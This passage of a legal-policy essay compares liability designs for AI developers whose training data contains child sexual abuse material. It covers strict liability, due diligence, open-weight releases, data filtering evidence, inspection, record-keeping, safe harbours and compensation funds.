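Without inspection, the developer with secret data causes ten times as much harm as the publisher but pays only about a quarter to a third as much. If the publisher kept its next dataset secret, it would save 2.8 million under strict liability or 2 million under due diligence. Both standards therefore discourage open data, but strict liability discourages it more.

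If inspection means both developers have to screen, due diligence costs them the same, because a careful developer owes no damages whether or not anyone can trace the remaining harm. Under strict liability, the publisher still pays 0.7 million more than its secretive rival, although both take the same care. Of the combinations in the table, only due diligence with inspection removes the extra cost of being open.

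*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of fast image generators, notes that the makers of such models usually don't disclose detailed information about their training data. Kamachee and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video generators to see how the developers had kept out explicit images. Eight reports didn't mention filtering the training data. One had a single sentence about it, yet that model was among those used disproportionately for explicit videos. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and got one short reply, which mentioned filtering without describing it. Outsiders therefore learn little about the data from an open-weight release, and an open-weight company is about as protected from audits as a closed one.

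### Costs and benefits that fall on others

Open developers give away most of the value they create. LAION, for example, earned nothing when *Haste Makes Waste?* trained its test model on LAION-Pop, a selection from LAION-5B, and used LAION's warning scores to remove explicit images. This filtering kept more than 90% of the collection.

Suppose a model is worth 10 million to society, of which its maker gains 3.5 million. Society should want the model, since proper screening and the harm that remains cost 4 million together. If victims trace all the harm, the maker pays those 4 million under strict liability and stops, and society loses a net benefit of 6 million. Under due diligence it pays 3 million and goes on. In general, strict liability stops a worthwhile model when

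*sW* < 4 < *W*,

where *W* is the model's total value and *s* the share its maker captures. A closed company that sold access and captured 60% of the same value would gain 6 million and go on under either standard. Strict liability would therefore favour companies that charge for their models over those that give them away, even if both screened equally well.

This is a good argument against strict liability for open developers, but its supporters should admit that due diligence keeps the model available by leaving victims with 1 million of uncompensated harm. Survivors in effect subsidise free software. A public grant of just over half a million would also keep the developer operating under strict liability, and the victims would be compensated. But somebody would have to decide which models deserved grants, which is about as hard as deciding what care is reasonable.

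The argument also includes uncaptured benefits but not uncaptured harm. An open release can cause such harm if people use the model to make abuse images that nobody traces to it. If that harm exceeded 6 million in the example, society would be better off without the model, but due diligence would still allow its release.

Screening costs weigh more on small teams, but computing accounts for less of that burden than one might expect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training text for a set of language models in about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia chips. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, this would cost less than $9,000. Images would cost more to process, but the cost would still grow roughly with the size of the dataset. Other costs don't shrink with the dataset: agreements with hotlines, legal advice, secure storage and people trained to look at flagged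 images. If these came to $500,000, they would take up a tenth of a small laboratory's $5 million budget and a thousandth of a company's $500 million budget.

Screening costs least when the publisher does it once for everybody. If ten teams each spent 3 million screening the same collection, they would pay 30 million for work the publisher could have done for 3 million. After the publisher's screening, the teams would still need to check the collection against newer hash lists, since hotlines keep adding images, but this costs much less than screening from scratch. A rule that drives out dataset publishers therefore raises screening costs for the small developers who relied on them.

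Small organizations also can't pay large damages. In the earlier example of a 1 in 100 chance of claims worth $1 billion, a publisher with $2 million in assets that doesn't screen has an expected loss of only $20,000, so neither standard gives it much reason to spend $3 million on screening. A hub that refuses unscreened datasets, or a funder that requires screening, would influence such a publisher more than a court would.

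### Whether open weights deserve stricter treatment

The comparison so far favours leniency towards open developers, but there is also a case for treating them more strictly. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they release it, and users can remove safeguards added after training, such as output filters. Teaching the model something it never learned is harder, so filtering the training data may be the most durable safeguard an open-weight developer has. On this view, the law should have stricter filtering requirements for open releases than for closed ones.

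*Deep Ignorance* has the best evidence for durability. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained some models on all the text and others on text without biology documents that could be relevant to weapons. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the collection. A milder version used a classifier in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that the strictest filter would have dropped, and took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

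The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tests but much worse on questions about the missing biology. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further training as models with the best safeguards added after training.

However, the experiment used multiple-choice questions about biology, and the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also discuss studies in which filtering out toxic language did not reliably make models safer. They suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge found in few documents, but badly against general tendencies. The ability to produce abuse images is probably closer to a general tendency, since a model can draw on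 lawful pictures of adults and of children.

The main evidence on image models comes from Kamachee and colleagues' comparison of three generations of Stable Diffusion on Civitai. Stability AI trained version 1 on largely unfiltered web images and removed adult content from the data for version 2. It gave no comparable details about the data for the next model, SDXL. Searches for explicit images returned more than 179,000 results for version 1, 128 for version 2, and more than 300,000 for SDXL.

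These totals overstate the filter's effect, because hardly anyone used version 2 for anything. The study also counted versions that users had adapted, and reported the ratio of explicit versions to others. The last column gives the number of other versions, calculated from that ratio.

| | Explicit adapted versions | Explicit per other version | Other adapted versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 76,000 |
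| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 28,000 |

Explicit versions made up about a third of the total for version 1, a sixth for version 2 and two fifths for SDXL. Filtering coincided with a halving of the explicit share, a substantial effect but far smaller than the thousandfold fall in search results. Some users said they had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make explicit images, so the filter may partly explain its unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues concede that changes in the model's design or in users' preferences may also have contributed.

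The Chinese company Moonshot AI applied the same idea to hacking. Before the open release of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, announced in October 2026, it removed cyberattack material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in later training, while keeping general coding skills. In Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still far better at them than its predecessor. General coding skill probably explains much of the remaining hacking ability, just as lawful pictures explain much of what an image model can do.

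A survivor who blames a model's output on illegal training images would ideally compare the model with one trained without them. Moonshot had such a pair of models for its hacking data, one trained with the data and one without. A developer that makes this kind of comparison for its own purposes could later have to produce it in court.

However, as described earlier, Creţu and colleagues concluded that filtering out pictures of children doesn't protect open-weight models. They also found that their filtered models had trouble with related subjects, such as playgrounds. They add that Stable Diffusion 2 could still produce explicit images despite its filter.

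The evidence gives some support to filtering training data before an open release, but mostly to filtering lawful material. Removing all adult content, most of which is legal to possess, might change what a model can do, while removing a few thousand illegal photographs from billions of images would hardly change it. The durability argument is therefore about how safely a developer designs its model, and gives little reason for stricter liability over illegal items in the data.

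If a model has memorised a survivor's photograph, an open release gives everyone who downloads the model a copy that nobody can withdraw. This risk justifies more care before release, but a due diligence standard already provides for that, because greater expected harm makes more precautions reasonable. In the running example, exhaustive review costs 6 million more than proper screening and prevents another half a million in harm. It would become reasonable for an open release only if openness made the harm more than twelve times as great. A developer could more cheaply remove duplicates, which make memorisation more likely, or test whether the model has memorised lawful images, as a substitute for testing with illegal ones.

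*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) confirms that many older models whose developers never screened their data for CSAM are still easy to find. Some people object that this makes stricter rules for new models pointless, but Kamachee and colleagues reply that making misuse harder reduces harm even if it doesn't prevent it. Their reply is stronger for video, where the technology is still improving quickly and an old model is a poor substitute for a new one. Keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee safety either. In the weeks after late December 2025, people used Grok to make as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to a figure Kamachee and colleagues cite. Because Grok is closed, though, xAI could at least change it for all its users.

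### How existing rules adjust for openness

The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts non-commercial open-source software, which fits the argument about uncaptured value fairly well because the party that earns money from the model pays for its defects. But an open-weight company that gives a model away to attract customers for its other services may be acting commercially and so not qualify. One weakness of the exemption is that no manufacturer is liable if someone runs a volunteer's model at home and harms a third person with it. Another is that the volunteer qualifies even without having screened any training data.

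The AI Act also exempts developers of open-source models from preparing some of the technical documentation that Article 53 requires, unless the model poses a systemic risk. They must still publish the summary of training content. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but they don't have to publish the training data. The exemption therefore rewards developers for releasing weights, which can't be recalled if a mistake is found later, but not for publishing the data that would help outsiders find mistakes. Legislators could correct this by reserving the most generous treatment for developers that publish their data, or at least a list of sources and a record of how they screened them.

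The EU's new ban on systems that generate abuse images adjusts more carefully for how a system is released. Recital 12 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* says that when people get around a system's safeguards, the provider's corrective measures need only be reasonable for that system, given its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". A provider that keeps control of its system, for example through a website, may also have to follow up and report misuse. The recital's sentence on preventive measures does not mention release strategy.

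So the recital relaxes an open developer's duties after release but leaves those before release unchanged. This is sensible, because an open developer has as much control as any other developer before release but can do little afterwards. The recital may even make data cleaning more important for open models in practice, because most of the other safeguards it lists, such as filters on prompts and outputs, work only while the provider runs the system or the user leaves them on.

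Australia's standard notes that some providers lack visibility or control of their models. This is realistic for a small business that runs an image app on someone else's model, but it can leave nobody with a duty to screen the data. A better rule would accept lack of visibility as an excuse only if the business had asked for screening records or chosen a model that came with them. Developers would then have a commercial reason to keep records, because their customers would need them.

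### Closing the audit gap

Confidential inspection would let a regulator check secret data without making them public. The developer would compute a hash of every item on download, before resizing any images, and the inspector would compare those hashes with the lists of several hotlines. The inspector would learn which items matched and almost nothing about the rest. At LAION-5B's rate of one known abuse link in 2.6 million entries, a random sample of 10 million hashes would have about a 98% chance of including at least one match. But comparing hashes takes so little computation that the inspector might as well check them all.

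A dishonest developer could hand over the hashes of a cleaned dataset instead of the one it trained on. To prevent this, the law could require the developer to deposit a single hash of the whole list of hashes with the regulator before training, because any later change to the list would produce a different hash. This would not reveal items left off the list from the start, so the inspector would also need to compare the list with download logs, or with samples of what the training program read.

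Under strict liability, any illegal image in the training data is a breach. Under due diligence, an inspector who finds a match must also check whether the image was already on the lists when the developer screened its data. The inspector cannot do this unless the developer recorded the date and the version of each list.

For this reason, inspection works best with a duty to keep records. The useful records are the web address, download date and hash of each item, the screening lists and tools used, and the number of items removed. For 5 billion images, hashes of 32 bytes each take up 160 gigabytes and addresses averaging 100 bytes take up another 500 gigabytes, which together fit on one ordinary hard drive. The developer can keep the hash of an abuse image after deleting the picture. eSafety's standard already has a section on record-keeping, but records of compliance will show little about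 training data if the service had no duty to screen that data.

A record-keeping duty would work poorly alongside a pure knowledge standard. Each entry might later show that the developer knew about illegal material, so its lawyers would advise it to record as little as the law allowed. Under a due diligence standard, a careful developer would want records because they would be its defence.

Some developers will keep no records, and courts need a way to respond. Federal courts in the United States can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them. This doesn't cover a developer that never made any records. A statute could require courts to presume that a developer who can't produce the required records didn't screen its data, and that the data included the claimant's picture.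 In the running example, where victims trace one harm in ten, a developer screens properly only if that share rises above half under due diligence, or two thirds under strict liability. A presumption might raise it that far, because secrecy is the main reason the share is so low.

Such a presumption needs limits, or anyone with a photograph online could sue every developer with poor records. The claimant should first show that her picture was public when the developer gathered its data and was of a kind its crawler collected. The developer should be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as a contract with a screening service. The rule would place almost no burden on publishers of open data, since the published dataset is most of the record. It would be the first rule discussed here to make openness an advantage in court.

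Under strict liability, even a careful publisher of open data could be liable for illegal items that outsiders find in it. A law could protect the publisher from damages for those items if it had screened the data before release, withdrew the items promptly, reported them to a hotline and told known users to update their copies. In effect, the publisher would face a due diligence standard for as long as its data stayed open. The law would need to require screening before release, because otherwise the protection would encourage publishers to release unscreened data and let volunteers find the abuse images after other people had downloaded them.

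LAION would have met some of these conditions in 2023 and might have failed others. It had a filter, withdrew the dataset within a day of learning of the findings, and later worked with hotlines. But it had not used hash lists before release, and it had no reliable way to reach everyone who had copied the old version. Requiring registration before download would let publishers contact those people and would take researchers little effort. Some people might still ignore a notice to delete their copies, and the survivor would need a claim against them instead.

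## Which combinations of the two standards have been proposed?

Most recent proposals for AI liability soften strict liability with defences, or add fixed duties to negligence. An exception is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states. It would make developers of the largest models strictly liable for catastrophes, such as a hundred deaths or more than a billion dollars of property damage, even if they took care. The institute reasons that care can't eliminate the risk and that no victim could bear such a loss. The bill wouldn't help a survivor whose photograph is in a training set, and it exempts universities and independent suppliers of datasets. But it limits an open-weight developer's liability to harm within five years of release, which would suit smaller harms too, since copies of a model can circulate indefinitely.

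A 2025 study for the European Parliament also favours strict liability, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*, its proposed regime would remove the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The AI Act applies the term "high-risk" to uses such as hiring and medical devices, so most image generators would fall outside the proposal.

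In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report on AI agents, Haykel (2025) describes liability as the stick, immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure as the carrot, and no-fault compensation as the net. Haykel thinks the main task is to combine them.

### Strict liability with a compliance defence

Under this design, a developer escapes liability only by proving that it took the required precautions. Gupta's proposal on "unvetted" datasets can be read as proposing this. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 already uses the same design. A company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent this.

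Under the compliance defence, the survivor doesn't have to obtain the developer's logs, because the developer must produce them to defend itself. A developer that skipped the required checks also can't argue that the checks would have missed her photograph anyway. In a negligence case, that argument would succeed if no hotline had listed the photograph yet. The compliance defence is therefore harsher than negligence on developers that don't check, but about as lenient on those that do.

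Any fixed list of precautions goes out of date. The Internet Watch Foundation gave LAION 2.2 million hashes for its 2024 clean-up, and by March 2026 the foundation's list had grown to more than 3 million, according to its report *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026). A developer still using the 2024 list would miss everything added since. Kale and colleagues warn that narrow requirements quickly become outdated as AI changes, while overly broad ones lead to inconsistent enforcement.

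Legislators could avoid part of this problem by requiring developers to use the lists current on the day of download and to check again before release. The word "adequate" in the Bribery Act is even more flexible, because the government can update its guidance without a new statute. But a defence that vague is close to negligence with the burden of proof reversed, and a small publisher would again not know in advance whether it had done enough. The best compromise is probably guidance that a regulator revises every year and that protects anyone who followed the version in force at the time.

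### Care fixed by a regulator

A regulator could decide in advance what a careful developer would do, whereas in an ordinary negligence case a court decides this years later. The Internet Watch Foundation wants developers in the EU to use its lists of hashes and web addresses to keep known abuse images out of training data. It also wants compulsory testing before release, and binding duties to back up the voluntary codes. "Permitting testing is not the same as requiring it," it argues. Britain has so far chosen only to permit testing, through the defence described earlier.

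Kale and colleagues would require developers to disclose whether they filtered their training data for CSAM. They looked for public documentation of 14 popular image and video generators and found it for nine. Only the documents for OpenAI's two Sora models discussed CSAM. The other developers may well have safeguards they don't describe, but survivors and customers can't tell whether they do.

These would be regulatory duties, but a court could also use them as the standard of care when a survivor sues. In American negligence law, breaking a safety rule usually proves carelessness, but a court can still decide that a defendant who obeyed the rule should have done more. Some proposals would stop courts from requiring more than the rule does. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and AI regulation, told Canadian legislators that industry needs some certainty, according to openparliament.ca. She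 would have regulators determine which controls make a given use safe for now, so that companies can rely on them.

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, has proposed a safe harbour for developers that meet the standards of licensed private bodies. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, which discusses his plan, explains that Ball regards the safe harbour as transitional and would not extend it to developers that lose control of a model. Because the plan deals with misuse by other people, it also wouldn't cover a developer's own copying of abuse images.

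Large companies would have a strong influence on any such standard. They can afford to send staff to committee meetings, and they gain if the standard requires only what they already do or something that smaller rivals can't afford. Child protection groups can have commercial interests too. Thorn, for example, sells detection software, and its staff wrote the paper by Kale and colleagues with university researchers.

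Judge Hand dealt with a similar problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court with that power could reject a standard that the largest developers had set too low, but developers would then lose the certainty that Hadfield wants to give them. A standard too expensive for small developers is easier to deal with, because a regulator could offer free hash matching to everyone required to do it.

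### The AI harbour

Lin and Guan (2025), in *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, start from section 512, the American copyright safe harbour for online services. It fits AI badly because a model helps create what it delivers, a copyright owner can't ask for the removal of an output that only one user has seen, and responsibility is divided among several companies. Lin and Guan would therefore give each company immunity in exchange for duties suited to its role.

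Data suppliers would have to disclose where their data came from. Developers would have to curate their datasets, reduce memorisation and watermark what their models generate. Deployers, the companies that offer a model to users, would have to filter outputs, handle complaints and act against repeat infringers. A new "AI Division" of the US Copyright Office would certify and audit companies and endorse technical standards developed jointly with industry.

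This division of labour is sensible, since a dataset publisher knows its sources but never sees a user's prompt. Audits would also let an official inspect secret training data, which few other proposals offer. But Lin and Guan focus mainly on what models generate, and leave the legality of training to fair use and similar exceptions. The safe harbour wouldn't protect the publisher of a collection like Books3 from liability for its own copying.

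Industry's role in the standards invites the same objection as before, that companies would be judging themselves. Lin and Guan can reply that the AI Division must endorse each standard and check compliance. A harder problem is that many developers already have most of the protection the safe harbour offers, because since *Cox* a company that merely helps others infringe is liable only if it intended them to do so. Congress would have to increase liability outside the safe harbour before many companies would accept audits to qualify for it.

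Lin and Guan believe that the EU, Britain and Hong Kong could adapt the design to their own laws. In a related proposal, Chinese scholars have drafted an AI law that would strengthen the safe harbour for generative AI services and clarify fair use for training open-source models, according to MLex, a legal news service.

### A reasonable alternative design for copyright

Copyright owners who sue over what a model's users generate face the rule from *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984). The US Supreme Court held that Sony wasn't liable for selling the Betamax video recorder, because the recorder had substantial lawful uses. A later justice estimated that only about 9% of recordings were authorised, so nearly every AI model would pass this test. Some groups told the Copyright Office that AI systems are like video recorders and that only their users should be liable.

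Anderson, writing as a law student at New York University, argues that the law may reward developers for giving up control of their models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can supervise its users, so it may be liable for infringement that it profits from and fails to stop. A developer that releases the weights and has no further contact with users usually avoids this liability.

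Anderson would replace the *Sony* rule with the reasonable-alternative-design test, which the copyright scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer borrowed from product liability. Courts would consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced infringement by users. Menell and Nimmer think Sony would have won under this test too, because the possible changes would have made the Betamax much worse for lawful users. Anderson's version, "RAD-plus", also covers how a developer runs its service, including its filters, red teaming and whether it bars repeat infringers. In return, Congress could give developers that take reasonable precautions some protection from liability for infringement by the users they supervise.

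Under Anderson's test, a developer that didn't remove duplicates from its data would probably be liable when users reproduce lyrics its model has memorised, even if it released the weights and had no further contact with those users. Removing duplicates is feasible and inexpensive, and hardly makes a model less useful.

Courts may struggle to establish afterwards what was feasible at a given date, particularly when developers keep their methods secret. Developers might also avoid inventing safeguards that courts would then require. Anderson answers that a standard that rises with technology is better than conditions Congress fixed in 1998, and that the leading companies can afford to meet it. He admits that the worry about safeguards depends on who invents them, since outside researchers have no reason to avoid inventing them. His point about money is less convincing for small open-weight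 developers, who would be newly exposed to liability.

Anderson described the law as it stood in late 2025 and thought courts more likely than Congress to adopt the test. *Cox* has since made adoption by courts very unlikely, because a careless design doesn't show that a developer intended infringement. A US Senate draft would apply a related idea to harm in general. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, developers would face claims in both negligence and strict liability. Claimants wouldn't have to prove an alternative design if the developer's own was "manifestly unreasonable", as it might be for an image model trained without any hash matching. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* says the draft is unlikely to advance in its current form.

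### Insurance and compensation funds

Under a due diligence standard or a compliance defence, the survivor gets no compensation if a careful developer misses an illegal photograph. Faure and Li (2022) examine compulsory insurance for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, but such insurance doesn't change this, because liability insurance pays only when the insured is liable.

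A fund can pay when nobody is liable or when the victim can't find out who is. EU countries require drivers to have insurance, and a national body in each country compensates people injured by an uninsured or unidentified car. A survivor whose photograph is in several secret datasets is in much the same position as someone hit by an unidentified car, because neither can find out who is liable.

A similar arrangement covers oil spills. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, governments made shipowners strictly liable and set up a fund for damage that the owners don't cover. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay into the fund. A fund for training data could likewise exempt small developers from contributing.

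Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a state-backed fund modelled on programmes for people injured by vaccines. Tran focuses on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision and may cause harm while obeying every rule. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) outlines a global fund, because AI harms cross borders more easily than court judgments do. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* recommends a fund for harm that nobody could foresee. Developers have good reason to expect abuse images in web-scale datasets, so that argument doesn't apply to them. The better argument for a fund here is that victims can't trace the harm.

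The United States has had a fund for victims of abuse images since 2018, and people convicted of abuse image offences pay for it. A victim can choose a single payment of $35,000, adjusted for inflation. Congress could also finance the fund with a levy on AI developers, but it would have to change who qualifies, because payments now depend on a conviction involving the victim's images.

Funds can weaken deterrence. If every developer pays the same levy, none saves money by screening. The levy could instead depend on how well a developer screens. Suppose the developer in the earlier example of four screening options trains on two billion images. A levy of half a cent per unscreened image would cost it $10 million, the full expected harm. If it screened properly and the levy fell to a twentieth of a cent per image, it would pay $1 million in levies plus $3 million for screening, or $4 million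 in total. It would then have the same incentive as under strict liability with perfect tracing, without victims having to trace anything. But the fund would need inspectors to verify which developers had screened properly.

### Two billion links and one photograph

In a hypothetical case, a non-profit publishes two billion links to images after checking the images against one hotline's hash list. A company downloads the images, relies on that check instead of running its own, and releases an open-weight model. A year later, a researcher finds that the dataset links to a photograph of a survivor's abuse, which another hotline had listed before the non-profit published the links. The case is quite realistic, because at the rate found in LAION-5B, a dataset of this size would contain about 770 links to known abuse images.

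Assume that the law counts the copying of her photograph as harm, and that the required care includes matching against both hotlines' lists.

| Design | Who pays | Who must prove what | What would have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with a compliance defence | Both | She proves that each copied her photograph; each must prove it made the required checks | Matching against both lists |
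| Negligence with care fixed by a regulator | Both | She proves that each skipped a check that would have caught it | Matching against both lists |
| AI harbour, if it covered abuse images | The company, if she also wins under ordinary law | Each shows that it met its own duties; she proves the rest | Better curation by the company |
| Reasonable alternative design | Nobody, unless users infringe copyright | The copyright owner proves that a better design was feasible | Removing duplicates, if the model memorised a work |
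| Compensation fund | The fund | She proves that the picture shows her and was in a covered dataset | Nothing changes her payment, but screening lowers the levy |

The AI harbour that Lin and Guan propose would not help her, because it concerns copyright and her abuser probably owns the copyright in the photograph. Even if the harbour were extended beyond copyright, the non-profit would be immune if it had honestly disclosed its sources, because data suppliers would have no duty to screen.

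The first two designs give different results if the hotline listed the photograph only after the company released its model. Hash matching would then have missed the photograph, so neither defendant would pay in negligence, even though the company checked nothing. With a compliance defence, both would still pay, because neither can prove that it made the required checks. If both had made them, neither would pay under either design, and she would need the fund.

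A rule that accepted a check against any one recognised list would clear the non-profit of liability but not the company. The company would reasonably object that repeating the publisher's work is wasteful. The law could let it rely on the publisher's records if it also compared the files with hashes added since publication, which takes little work. But that shortcut would have missed the photograph, because the hash the publisher lacked was older than the dataset. The company would have had to ask which lists the publisher used.

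If the non-profit can't pay its share, the survivor needs either payment from its insurer or a rule that lets her collect everything from the company. The Future of Life Institute's bill has such a rule for catastrophes, and it lets a developer that has paid recover a share from the other developers responsible. Applying the rule here would give the company a good reason to choose publishers that screen carefully or carry insurance.

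None of the designs provides a way to recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Kale and colleagues note that the person who finds the image may struggle to persuade the original developer to retrain the model. Even new users may therefore get a version trained on the image.
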